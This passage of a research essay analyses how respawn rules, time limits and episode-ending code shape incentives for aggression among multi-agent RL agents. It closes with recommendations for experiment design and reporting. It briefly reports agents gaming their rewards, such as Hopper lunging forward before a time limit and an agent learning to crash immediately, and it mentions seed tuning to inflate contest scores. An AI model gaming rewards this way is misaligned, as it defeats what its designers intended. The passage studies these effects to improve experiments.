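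With two agents, a longer delay makes attacking more attractive in all three columns. The finding in Gathering that agents were more aggressive when removal lasted longer therefore doesn't depend on how the code treated tagged agents, although the amount of aggression might.

The effect is different in larger groups. With eight agents, raising the respawn delay from 25 steps to 100 lowers the value of an attack from −2.6 to −3.7 if the victim's training record continues after death. If the episode ends at death, the value rises from −5.5 to −5.1, because the victim already loses everything at the shorter delay and only the killer's gain can still grow. Two laboratories could therefore vary the same delay in the same eight-agent game and find opposite effects on the incentive to attack, because their code treats death differently.

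The way the training code treats death can also have nearly the same effect as a change in the game's rules. In the 2017 Doom contest, the average bot scored about 0.056 frags per second in play. A bot that chooses an action every fourth frame, with a discount factor of 0.99, looks about 11 seconds ahead, so it loses about 0.64 frags if its episode ends at death. An even fight is then worth about 0.18 frags, even if the bot would have respawned at once in the actual game. The ten-second respawn wait that the organisers introduced lowered the value of an even fight to about 0.19 frags, because a dead bot loses about 0.56 frags during the wait and its killer loses a little by having one target fewer. A builder could thus have produced nearly the same caution under the 2016 rules by ending the training episode at every death.

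### Time limits

Researchers first worked through this problem for time limits. Most experiments reset the game after a fixed number of steps, either because the task has a time limit or because resetting makes training easier. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, argued that the code should count no future reward after the limit if the limit is part of the task, and should otherwise count the estimated future reward.

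Three learners trained on a small grid where one goal gave a reward of 50 and another gave 20. Each move subtracted 1 from the reward, and every run stopped after three steps.

- A learner that took the limit for a real ending, but couldn't see how much time was left, always headed for the nearest goal, even when it couldn't get there in time.
- With the remaining time as an extra input, the learner stayed where it was when no goal was within reach.
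- A learner that counted the estimated future at the limit always went for the goal worth 50.

All three had the same grid, rewards and resets, so the differences in behaviour came from the training code and the clock.

How training code handles time limits can change whether an agent learns to avoid death. An episode for the simulated robot Hopper normally ends when it falls. When Pardo and colleagues showed the learner the time remaining and treated the time limit as a true ending, it learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, because falling afterward lost it no reward. When the code instead included the rewards expected after the limit, Hopper learned to hop for at least a million steps from training runs of only 200.

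Knowing how much time is left can also affect when agents attack each other. In the two-agent example, attacking stops being worthwhile in roughly the last 14 steps of an episode. Agents can learn this only if the code treats the reset as a real ending and they can tell how near it is. In another of Pardo and colleagues' tests, a driver stuck behind a queue of cars could wait or risk a fatal crash by overtaking. Learners with a clock adjusted the risk to the time left, while those without one learned a fixed mix of waiting and overtaking for each position. Agents in Gathering choose actions from their current view alone, so they probably couldn't time their attacks this way.

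The truce between Fanti's two agents depends on the same choice. A kill that ends the episode deprives the killer of future reward only if the code counts no reward after the final step. If the code had treated that step as a cut-off, it would still have credited the killer with estimated future reward, leaving it little reason to spare its opponent. The agents did spare each other, which is consistent with code that counts no reward after the final step.

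Pardo and colleagues noted that the standard control tasks at the time reported time limits to the learner as real endings. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard programming interface between agents and their environments, instead defines two separate signals: termination, when no further reward can be collected from the state reached, and truncation, when a time limit stops an episode that could have continued. In its example of a racing game, termination after a set number of laps makes the agent optimise for exactly that many laps, while truncation makes it drive as if the race continued. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) had already found significant gains on two simulated walking tasks, Ant and HalfCheetah, from including estimated future reward at time limits, and described this choice as often overlooked or undocumented.

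Neither of the two signals fits an agent that respawns, because the agent can still earn rewards after it dies and its death isn't an arbitrary time limit. Sending either one misstates how much reward the agent loses by dying. To get that loss right, the training code has to continue the agent's record through the respawn.

### Losing a life in Atari

Atari games have a simple kind of respawning, in which a player with several lives reappears after losing one and continues until none are left. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) reports that the first benchmark results on these games came from episodes that ended only when the game was over. The 2015 paper that made deep Q-networks famous instead ended training episodes at every lost life, but tested its agents on whole games.

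Machado and colleagues note that agents whose episodes end only at game over often have difficulty learning what losing a life means. Discounting probably explains much of this. Suppose an agent has five lives of 300 steps each, earns 1 per step and uses a discount factor of 0.99. Losing the first life immediately lowers its discounted return by less than 0.001, because the end of the game is 1,200 steps away. Losing the last life as soon as it starts lowers the return by about 95. If the episode ends at every lost life, losing any life at its start lowers the return by about 95.

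*Observe and Look Further* (2018) argues that ending the episode at a lost life makes an agent risk-averse, since an action that leads to the ending has a value of 0. The paper still ended episodes only at game over or after 50,000 steps, because the human expert whose play it used had been allowed to continue after losing a life.

Whether the extra caution helps depends on the game. In *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017), the agent trained to treat each lost life as the end of an episode did significantly better throughout training in Seaquest, a submarine game. *Dopamine* (2018), which describes a research framework, reports that the method improved performance in some of the simpler games. It also cites earlier work in which the method hurt performance in other games because agents couldn't learn the true consequences of losing a life, and its default settings leave the method off.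 Machado and colleagues recommend ending episodes only at game over, partly to avoid relying on information specific to each game. They base this on earlier studies, not on a comparison of their own.

If the training code ends the episode each time an agent loses a life, the agent also can't learn that what it achieves in one life can help it in the next. In Breakout, where the player clears bricks with a ball, bricks broken in one life stay broken in the next. In a multi-agent game, the equivalent would be territory, dropped items or a rival still out of play when the agent returns.

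None of these comparisons counted risky actions. A higher score in Seaquest could come from more careful play or from a clearer learning signal.

### An ending can act as a penalty by itself

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) gives more direct evidence about behaviour, though it studies only a single policy. The policy is fine-tuned while an expert watches it act and stops it when it goes wrong. The researchers first treated each stop as the end of the episode and set the additional training reward to zero, so that reward did not discourage stops. The policy still learned to avoid them, but it also drifted away from its original behaviour and its success rate collapsed.

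The policy could collect the other terms of its objective only while the episode continued, so ending the episode acted as a penalty that outweighed everything else. The researchers then treated stops as cut-offs and still counted the next situation in the estimate of future reward. That suits their case because the expert's stop isn't part of the task. In a game where an opponent's shot removes an agent, the same change would remove a real penalty.

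When an agent expects its future rewards to be negative, ending the episode becomes attractive. In a task from *Hierarchical Lead Critic based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one collision ends the episode for the whole group. When the researchers cut the penalty for dying from 500 to 320, one of the algorithms they compared soon learned to crash immediately.

### Credit for what happens after an agent dies

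In team games, an agent's actions may help its teammates win after it dies, so it should also learn from rewards that come after its death. *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Cohen, Teng and colleagues, 2021) calls the difficulty of learning from these later rewards "posthumous credit assignment".

In the game Dungeon Escape, five agents share a reward of 1 if one of them leaves through a locked door. A dragon carries the key, and an agent can kill it only by running into it, which removes both from the game, so one agent must die for the group to succeed.

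Cohen and colleagues compared three algorithms over ten training runs each. PPO, a standard method that here trained each agent separately, ended an agent's experience at its death. These agents learned to use a key when they saw one but didn't learn to get one. They escaped about half the time, when one of them happened to collide with the dragon, and their reward fell during training. Cohen and colleagues interpret this decline as a sign that the agents were learning to avoid the dragon, possibly to stay alive for when the key dropped, but don't report how often agents approached it.

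COMA, an algorithm with a shared value network, kept dead agents in an "absorbing state", a fixed input of zeros that lasts until the group finishes. It eventually found the best strategy, but MA-POCA, designed by Cohen and colleagues, learned faster. MA-POCA's value network takes in only the agents still in play, and a dead agent's last actions still get credit for the group's later reward. Cohen and colleagues also object to absorbing states because the network must process inputs for agents that no longer act. That problem would be severe in games like the 2023 Neural MMO contest, where many agents died early.

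The same choice arises in a team shooter. Suppose two teams are evenly matched, winning is worth 100 to every member, and an agent can trade its life for an opponent's, which raises its team's chance of winning from 50 to 80 percent. If the training code ends the agent's record at its death and leaves out later rewards, the trade lowers its expected reward from 50 to 0, so agents would learn to protect themselves. If the code still credits a dead agent with its team's result, the trade raises its expected reward from 50 to 80, so agents would learn to attack even when it gets them killed. The rules for death and winning are the same in both cases.

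Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, tested four ways of handling dead agents in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge. Units there fight scripted opponents, share one reward and don't return during the episode. The options apply to the value network, which sees more of the game than the agents do:

1. Replace a dead agent's input with zeros plus its identity number.
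2. Keep feeding it the normal description of the whole battle.
3. Discard every step after the death.
4. Use zeros without the identity number.

The first option clearly beat the second and third, and it also beat the fourth on a map where units take on different roles. Yu and colleagues think the normal description causes trouble because the part about the agent itself suddenly becomes zero when the agent dies, while the rest doesn't. Such inputs make up only about a fifth of the data, so the network predicts poorly for them. With one fixed input per dead agent, the network only has to learn an average of what the team earns after that agent's death. Its prediction errors were smaller with the fixed input on most maps.

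Discarding the dead steps is correct in theory if the code adds the team's later discounted reward to the agent's reward at the moment of death. But the estimate then depends on everything that happens in the rest of the battle, which makes it noisier. Leaving that reward out would recreate the problem in Dungeon Escape.

Recent work combines several of these methods. *Merging model-based control with multi-agent reinforcement learning for multi-agent cooperative teaming strategies* (2026) uses zeros for inactive agents, an identity number and a flag for whether an agent is active, and cuts off the value estimate once an agent becomes inactive. In *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025), the world runs until every agent is dead. Dead agents become invisible to the others, and their actions do nothing. Their observations show that they are dead, so they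 can learn that no further achievements are possible.

The 2025 paper also describes a risk in any game with elimination. Agents that survive longer collect more useful experience, so the strongest might improve fastest and widen their lead. A few increasingly skilled killers could then appear even if all agents started with equal incentives. The researchers didn't see this in 100 million steps of training.

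### Reading the experiments on respawn and permanent death

Most of these studies measured scores or win rates. Pardo and colleagues' grid, the expert's stops and, less directly, Dungeon Escape show changes in behaviour, but none of the studies measured how often agents attack each other. The effect of the code's treatment of death on aggression is therefore a prediction from the arithmetic and is still untested.

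Experiments with permanent death and individual rewards, such as the 2019 version of Neural MMO, are the easiest to interpret. A dead agent earns nothing more, so the training code accounts for the loss from dying correctly whether it ends the agent's episode at death or continues its record. An exception is when dead agents receive a penalty at every step, as in Fanti's medium and high variants, where it was −1. In the team games, that penalty could influence an agent only if its record continued after its death.

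If the training code ends an agent's episode at every death, an agent that respawns after ten steps should be as careful as one that dies permanently, because it never learns that it will return. A researcher who compared the two rules and found equally cautious agents might conclude that permanence doesn't matter, when both groups had learned to treat their own deaths as permanent. Any difference between the groups would come from the killers, who can still see how long their victims stay away.

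Training code that skips the respawn wait causes the opposite error. Agents would then seem reckless however long the wait is, and a designer might respond by lengthening it. That would not change how much the victim loses by dying, but it would give killers more time alone with the food.

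## How should an environment be designed and tested if elimination matters?

The best rules for death depend on the environment's purpose. A designer who wants skilled fighters needs agents to die often and return quickly. A designer who wants to know whether agents attack each other unprompted has to remove most of the reasons for attacking, then put them back one at a time.

### Settings for three purposes

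The table lists suggested starting points for three common purposes. They are based on the arithmetic in earlier sections and on scattered experiments, but they still need testing as complete designs.

| Rule | Skilled combat | Cooperation under temptation | Do agents attack unprompted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absence after death | Short | Long enough for an attack to pay, but the victim returns | Short at first, then long |
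| The victim's place | Empty until it returns | Empty until it returns | Filled at first, then empty |
| Goods of the dead | Destroyed; everyone returns with the same equipment | Dropped, or taken by the killer | Destroyed |
| Safe zone | None on a small map | None | None |
| Rewards | Kill reward, small death penalty | Food only | Food only |
| Ending rule | Fixed time | Fixed time | Fixed time |

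Agents need practice to learn to fight, and they get little of it if death is permanent and nobody replaces the dead. Eight agents can then produce at most seven kills in an episode, and an agent that dies early can't practice again until the reset. A short respawn delay gives each agent many more fights, and equal equipment on return keeps those fights close. However, agents trained this way learn to fight as if dying mattered little. If they will later play a battle royale, the last part of their training should use its permanent death, safe zone and ending rule.

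Switching off other parts of the game also focuses practice on combat. Choe and colleagues found that teams in their minigame King of the Hill spread out to forage, while teams in Sandwich, which has no foraging, moved in tight formations. They attribute the difference to foraging, although Sandwich also has larger teams and waves of hostile non-player characters. But agents that never forage can't learn when to gather food instead of fighting.

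A test of cooperation needs a game in which attacking benefits the attacker and harms the group. Leibo and colleagues express this as conditions on four average returns. R is what each agent gets when both are peaceful, and P is what each gets when both are aggressive. When an aggressive agent meets a peaceful one, the aggressive agent gets T and the peaceful one gets S. The game is a social dilemma if

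R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and also either T > R (greed) or P > S (fear).

Suppose a game grows 1,000 apples per episode, so two peaceful agents get 500 each. An aggressive agent facing a peaceful one gets 730 and leaves it 220, and the other 50 go uncollected while the aggressor aims. Two aggressive agents waste more and get 400 each. These invented numbers satisfy the conditions for a dilemma. But if aiming wasted nothing, the aggressor would get 780, and two aggressive agents would get 500 each, the same as two peaceful agents. Attacking would then only redistribute apples, and the pair would gain nothing by cooperating. A designer who wants a dilemma therefore needs fighting to reduce the total harvest as well as tempt each agent.

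Eliminated agents should respawn, because an agent that can't come back can't retaliate. Retaliation raises the respawn delay at which attacking becomes worthwhile to about 33 steps in the two-agent example, so the delay has to be longer than that for agents to still have a reason to attack. The drawback is that the useful range of settings may be narrow, and the designer has to find it by matching aggressive and peaceful policies against each other.

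Agents that cooperate with partners they trained with may not cooperate with strangers. *Melting Pot 2.0* tests this with "resident" and "visitor" scenarios. In resident scenarios, the trained agents are the majority and meet a few unfamiliar bots, which shows whether a peaceful group can withstand invaders. In visitor scenarios, a minority of trained agents joins a group of bots with its own habits. The paper also proposes measuring the bots' reward, since trained agents can score well by harming everyone else.

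A test of unprompted attacks should start with as few incentives to attack as possible. It should offer no kill reward, no loot and no prize for the last survivor, and it should replace every victim. Some incentives are easy to miss. In the 2023 Neural MMO contest, the organisers' baseline offered an optional "exploration" reward for generating game events, including causing damage. Takeru, one of the winning teams, kept this reward because it helped agents learn many tasks, but in a test of unprompted aggression it would give agents an incentive to hit each other.

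Without a kill reward, agents will likely attack rarely or never, which is hard to interpret because they may be peaceful or may never have learned to aim. A designer can check by training a separate group of identical agents with a kill reward. If this group learns to kill reliably, the unrewarded agents could probably have learned it too. A few peaceful runs are also weak evidence, because one training run may turn violent where another doesn't. If none of five runs produces attacks, up to 45 percent of all such runs could still do so at the usual 95 percent confidence level. With three runs the limit is 63 percent, and bringing it below 10 percent takes 29 runs.

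### Changing the killer's gain without changing the victim's loss

A longer respawn delay changes both quantities at once, so an experiment that varies only the delay can't show which one agents respond to. Three changes to the game separate the two quantities.

One option is to put a stand-in where the victim was. The victim still waits out the full respawn delay, but the stand-in eats the victim's share of the food, so the killer gains none. A stand-in that can't fight or take damage still leaves the killer safer than before the kill. One that plays like the victim restores the danger but also gives the killer a new target. Either version can work if the designer reports which one was used.

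A second option is to move the victim to a closed area with its own food for the length of the respawn delay, instead of removing it. The killer then has the original patch to itself, while the victim loses almost nothing. The closed area should supply only as much food as the victim used to get, because supplying as much as the whole original patch would reward being killed.

In the two-agent example (p = 0.6, q = 0.3, c = 2) with a 25-step delay and no discounting, these changes give four different values for the same attack:

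| | Killer gets the food | Stand-in eats the food |
|---|---|---|
| Victim goes without | +1.75 | −5.75 |
| Victim eats elsewhere | +5.5 | −2 |

In the bottom right cell, nobody gains or loses food, and the attack costs only its effort.

The third change applies to the goods the victim carried. The game can destroy them instead of passing them to the killer, so that the victim loses just as much but the killer gains nothing. It can also let the victim keep them and give the killer a copy. Copying should be limited, because two agents that respawn could otherwise take turns killing each other and both accumulate goods.

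### A two-by-two experiment

The clearest test of the account in the earlier sections would combine two lengths of time that an eliminated agent stays out with two ways of handling its empty place. Designers could run it in Gathering or any similar food game. The table gives the value of one attack in the two-agent example, now with a discount factor of 0.99.

| Absence | Vacancy left empty | Vacancy filled at once |
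|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | −0.6 | −3.4 |
| 100 steps | +7.5 | −11.5 |

Each hypothesis about what drives attacks predicts a different effect of the longer absence:

| What agents respond to | Vacancy left empty | Vacancy filled at once |
|---|---|---|
| Only the killer's gain | More attacks | No change |
| Only the victim's loss | Fewer attacks | Fewer attacks |
| Both, as in the formula | More attacks | Fewer attacks |
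| Neither | No change | No change |

The last row would fit agents that fire out of habit or by accident, or that never learned to aim.

Attacking loses reward at both lengths in the filled column on the right, so agents there may almost never attack, and a rate near zero can't fall much further. A kill reward of 6 in all four cells would solve this. It would raise every value by 3.6, so attacking in the filled column would roughly break even at 10 steps and clearly lose reward at 100. The stand-in must then be immune, or the killer could collect the reward again while its victim is away. The experiment would no longer test whether agents attack unprompted, but it would still test how they respond to the rules.

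The number of agents matters as much as the delay. With eight agents sharing the food and no kill reward, a longer absence lowers the value of attacking from −2.3 to −3.7 if the vacancy stays empty, and from −2.4 to −4.4 if it is filled. The formula therefore predicts the same pattern as the hypothesis that only the victim's loss matters. Testing with two agents, or on a map that splits a larger group into pairs, would distinguish the two explanations.

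The training code must continue an agent's record through its absence, or agents would treat both lengths as permanent.

After training, all four groups should also play under one shared set of rules. Their behavior in training may differ because they learned different habits, or only because the rules gave them different opportunities. If the groups still differ under identical rules, they have learned different habits.

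With ten runs per cell, the experiment needs 40 training runs. Choe and colleagues trained agents on their simplified team battle for about 100 million steps in a little over four hours on one desktop computer. Forty runs of that length would take about a week, so computing time probably doesn't explain the lack of such experiments.

### How to measure elimination

Raw kill counts depend on how many agents are alive, how long they live and how often they meet. The following invented results come from 128 agents in two 1,000-step episodes, one with permanent death and one in which dead agents respawn immediately.

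| | Permanent death | Immediate respawn |
|---|---|---|
| Kills | 96 | 240 |
| Steps lived, summed over agents | 48,000 | 128,000 |
| Kills per 1,000 steps lived | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Steps with a target in range | 6,000 | 32,000 |
| Attacks | 1,200 | 3,200 |
| Attack rate | 20% | 10% |
| Deaths from any cause | 120 | 600 |
| Share of deaths caused by agents | 80% | 40% |

Respawning produces two and a half times as many kills as permanent death, but kills per 1,000 steps lived are almost the same. Agents with one life attack twice as often when they have the chance, but they have fewer chances because the map empties. Reporting only total kills would suggest that permanent death makes agents more peaceful.

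The attack rate needs a clear definition of a chance to attack. In Neural MMO, an agent can attack targets within three tiles, and its observation includes a mask that marks valid targets. The denominator would be the number of steps on which that mask includes another player. Researchers should exclude steps on which the only nearby players are immune.

The share of deaths caused by other agents shows whether elimination is the main danger. In *ROAR*, agents lose health rapidly inside the toxic zone and can die there without being shot, so counting all deaths could overstate the fighting.

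A fourth measure is who struck first. An agent that only defends itself can have a high attack rate, so the rate alone isn't enough to identify aggressors. An attack can be counted as a first strike if neither agent has damaged the other in the previous 20 steps, and results should also be reported for at least one other window length. According to *Neural MMO 2.0*, the platform stores events such as successful hits as well as their outcomes, which should make this analysis possible without changing the game.

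The proportion of agents that have killed a player can be a misleading measure of aggression, because it rises with lifespan even if aggression stays the same. Suppose every agent kills at random at a rate of 2 per 1,000 steps. About 53 percent of those that live for 375 steps will have killed someone, compared with about 86 percent of those that live for 1,000 steps. The logging code that Choe and colleagues describe includes this proportion, but it also records the total steps lived by all agents, which is the number needed to calculate a kill rate.

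### What current platforms let a user set

*The Neural MMO Platform for Massively Multiagent Research* (2021) describes a platform whose users tailor environments by configuring game systems, and Liu and colleagues also say users can control the game mechanics flexibly. Users can configure fog, food and combat, but the documented settings don't cover the central rules for death.

| Rule | Neural MMO 2.0 and 2.1 | Melting Pot | *ROAR* |
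|---|---|---|---|
| Respawn delay | No setting listed | Fixed for each game | No return in the last-survivor game |
| Replacement of dead players | No setting listed | Fixed for each game | None |
| Goods of the dead | No setting listed | Fixed for each game | None described |
| Safe zone | Start, speed and final size | None in Territory | Fixed; covers the arena within five minutes |
| Spawn protection | Length, 20 ticks by default | Fixed for each game | None described |
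| Ending rule | Length; version 2.1 adds win conditions | Fixed for each game | One survivor, or five minutes |

Neural MMO 2.1 can automatically replace dead non-player characters, but its configuration reference lists no equivalent setting for players. It does list two debugging options that affect death: one prevents agents from dying except in the empty border around the map, and the other resets the whole world whenever any agent dies. The first could serve as a control, since attacks can't be attempts to remove a rival if agents can't die. The second would act as a harsh ending rule, because a kill would also stop the killer from earning more reward. By default, an agent gets −1 for dying and 0 otherwise, but users can write their own reward function.

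Experiments on respawning or looting in Neural MMO require new code. Neural MMO's code is open, so researchers can add these rules, but two laboratories that each write their own respawn rule may end up with different games.

Even a documented setting can be ambiguous. In the configuration reference, spawn protection means that agents older than 20 ticks can't attack agents younger than 20 ticks. Choe and colleagues describe the same setting as the number of ticks before new agents can be attacked. If all 128 agents enter together, as in the contests, they are always the same age, so they could fight from the start under the first description, but nobody could attack a player for 20 ticks under the second. Finding out which is right requires reading the code.

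Settings can also vary without the user choosing them. In each episode, the sample code for the Survival game in version 2.1 randomly picks when the fog starts, between ticks 32 and 255, and how fast it moves, between one tile every 7 ticks and one every 11. If the fog stops eight tiles from the centre, the default in the 2.0 documentation, it finishes closing somewhere between tick 424 and tick 871 of a 1,024-tick episode. The surviving agents may then spend anywhere from about 150 to 600 ticks crowded together. This variation probably helps agents generalise, but it adds noise to a comparison of death rules, so the fog should be off or identical in every episode of such a comparison.

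Each game in Melting Pot has its own fixed rules. A researcher can compare permanent removal in Territory with a 200-step absence in Predator-Prey, but the two games also differ in almost everything else. The rules also changed between versions. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, a wall that a player claims in Territory starts to give reward after 100 steps, compared with 25 in version 2.0.

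That change affects the incentive to kill. With a discount factor of 0.99, a newly claimed wall is worth about 37 percent of an active one under the 100-step rule and about 78 percent under the 25-step rule. With the odds used throughout, an attacker that takes most of its victim's walls can gain under the 25-step rule, but under the 100-step rule it loses on average even if it takes all of them. Two studies of "Territory" with permanent removal could reach opposite conclusions because they used different versions.

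*ROAR* has a map editor, and its code is open, so designers can vary how far apart agents start and how much cover they have. Its paper doesn't describe a respawn option.

### What a study should report

Published studies tend to report the parts of the death rules that matter for their own question. Leibo and colleagues vary the removal time and report the discount factor and a properly normalised attack rate, but they don't state in the text how many training runs they made for each setting, or what an agent's stored experience contains while it is out of play. Choe and colleagues report the discount factor, the training settings and five runs per curve, but their main results are lifespans, win ratings and completed tasks. *Melting Pot 2.0* states its removal rules, reports three training runs per game and compares agents by the reward they earn.

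A study of elimination should report at least the following:

- The game's version and any changes to its code.
- How long a dead agent stays out, in steps of the learning agent as well as in seconds, and where it returns.
- How long spawn protection lasts, and whether a protected agent can attack.
- Whether anyone takes the place of a dead agent, who it is, where it enters and how soon.
- What happens to the dead agent's goods, territory and unfinished tasks.
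- The zone's shape, start, speed, final size and damage.
- What ends the episode, and what the survivors earn until then.
- Every reward and penalty, including any bonuses that only help training.
- The discount factor.
- What the training code does at a death, during the absence and at the time limit.
- How many agents share each tile and each unit of food, at the start and as the episode goes on.
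- The number of training runs, with the result of each one.

The 2023 Neural MMO contest shows why this much detail is necessary. In *Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning*, team Mori reports that it meant to penalise death, but a coding error gave agents a reward of 0.02 for dying. Readers told only that there was "a small death penalty" would have believed the opposite of what happened. Publishing the code, or the average reward at death, would reveal such an error.

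The size of a reward also matters mainly in relation to the other rewards. Another entrant, Saidinesh Pola, rewarded agents with 0.00056 for killing an enemy and 0.03 for giving an item or gold to another player, so on these bonuses alone one gift was worth more than 50 kills.

Entrants also changed the death rules during training, which a paper describing only the official game would miss. The team Yao Feng started with 20 ticks of spawn protection, then drew a new length at random between 0 and 20 after each death, because agents trained with long protection might not cope without it. Takeru switched off the baseline's rule that stopped a game when fewer than eight agents survived, so that agents could collect the late rewards from difficult tasks. That rule would also matter for research on elimination, because games that stop early don't show how the last survivors treat each other.

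Mori also recommends tuning the random seed, the number that determines a training run's chance events. The team acknowledges that searching for a lucky seed can raise a contest score without making the method better. In an experiment on aggression, tuning the seed would be a serious mistake, because a researcher could pick whichever run showed the expected behaviour. When the organisers retrained the top five entries, only Mori's didn't quite reproduce its result, which they attributed to its sensitivity to the seed.

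The measure of success should also match the reward. In Survival, agents earn reward for staying alive and gain nothing by being the only one left, but Choe and colleagues rated them by who was the last one standing. An agent that peacefully shares the map until the end gets the full reward but may be rated lower than one that eliminates its rivals. Researchers who chose agents by that rating would favour killers, even though the reward doesn't favour them.

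### Do tuned rules only return the designer's assumptions?

A sceptic could say that these experiments are circular, because the designer decides that apples are scarce, that a beam removes rivals and that a removed rival leaves its apples behind. When agents learn to fire the beam, they have only found the solution the designer built in.

If agents fight in a study that tests one game with one respawn delay, the result shows that fighting can be learned in that setting, which may already have been predictable from arithmetic. It shows little about how common fighting would be under other reasonable rules.

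Leibo and colleagues offer a partial answer, which is to vary the environment's parameters and track measures of behaviour, such as the attack rate, as well as reward. The designer chooses the range of settings, but not whether, where or how sharply behaviour changes within it.

A designer can't always predict from the payoffs alone how a change in the agents will affect their behaviour. Leibo and colleagues compared Gathering with Wolfpack, in which two wolves chase prey and both get a reward if they are close together at the capture. When they matched cooperative and uncooperative policies in each game, both games produced prisoner's dilemmas. But larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. The researchers' explanation is that attacking is the harder behaviour to learn in Gathering, while hunting together is the harder one in Wolfpack.

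Agents have also behaved differently from what calculations suggested or designers intended, so some results were not simply built into the assumptions. The twelve agents in Harvest learned to use their beam although an equal-sharing model gave them almost no reason to, and Fanti's more "competitive" rules produced fewer kills.

A designer who varies the rules still decides which actions exist, and agents that can't talk, trade or recognise each other can't settle a conflict by those means. The designer also fixes the learning method. Leibo and colleagues say they aim to find out which social effects emerge when agents use a particular learning rule, so their results may not carry over to agents that learn differently, or to people.

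A researcher can weaken the objection by calculating the value of an attack in each setting before training starts. If the agents' attack rates follow those values, the experiment mainly confirms that agents respond to incentives, and the calculation is an easier way to choose rules. Where the rates don't match the values, the designer did not build in the result, and the researcher can look for its cause.
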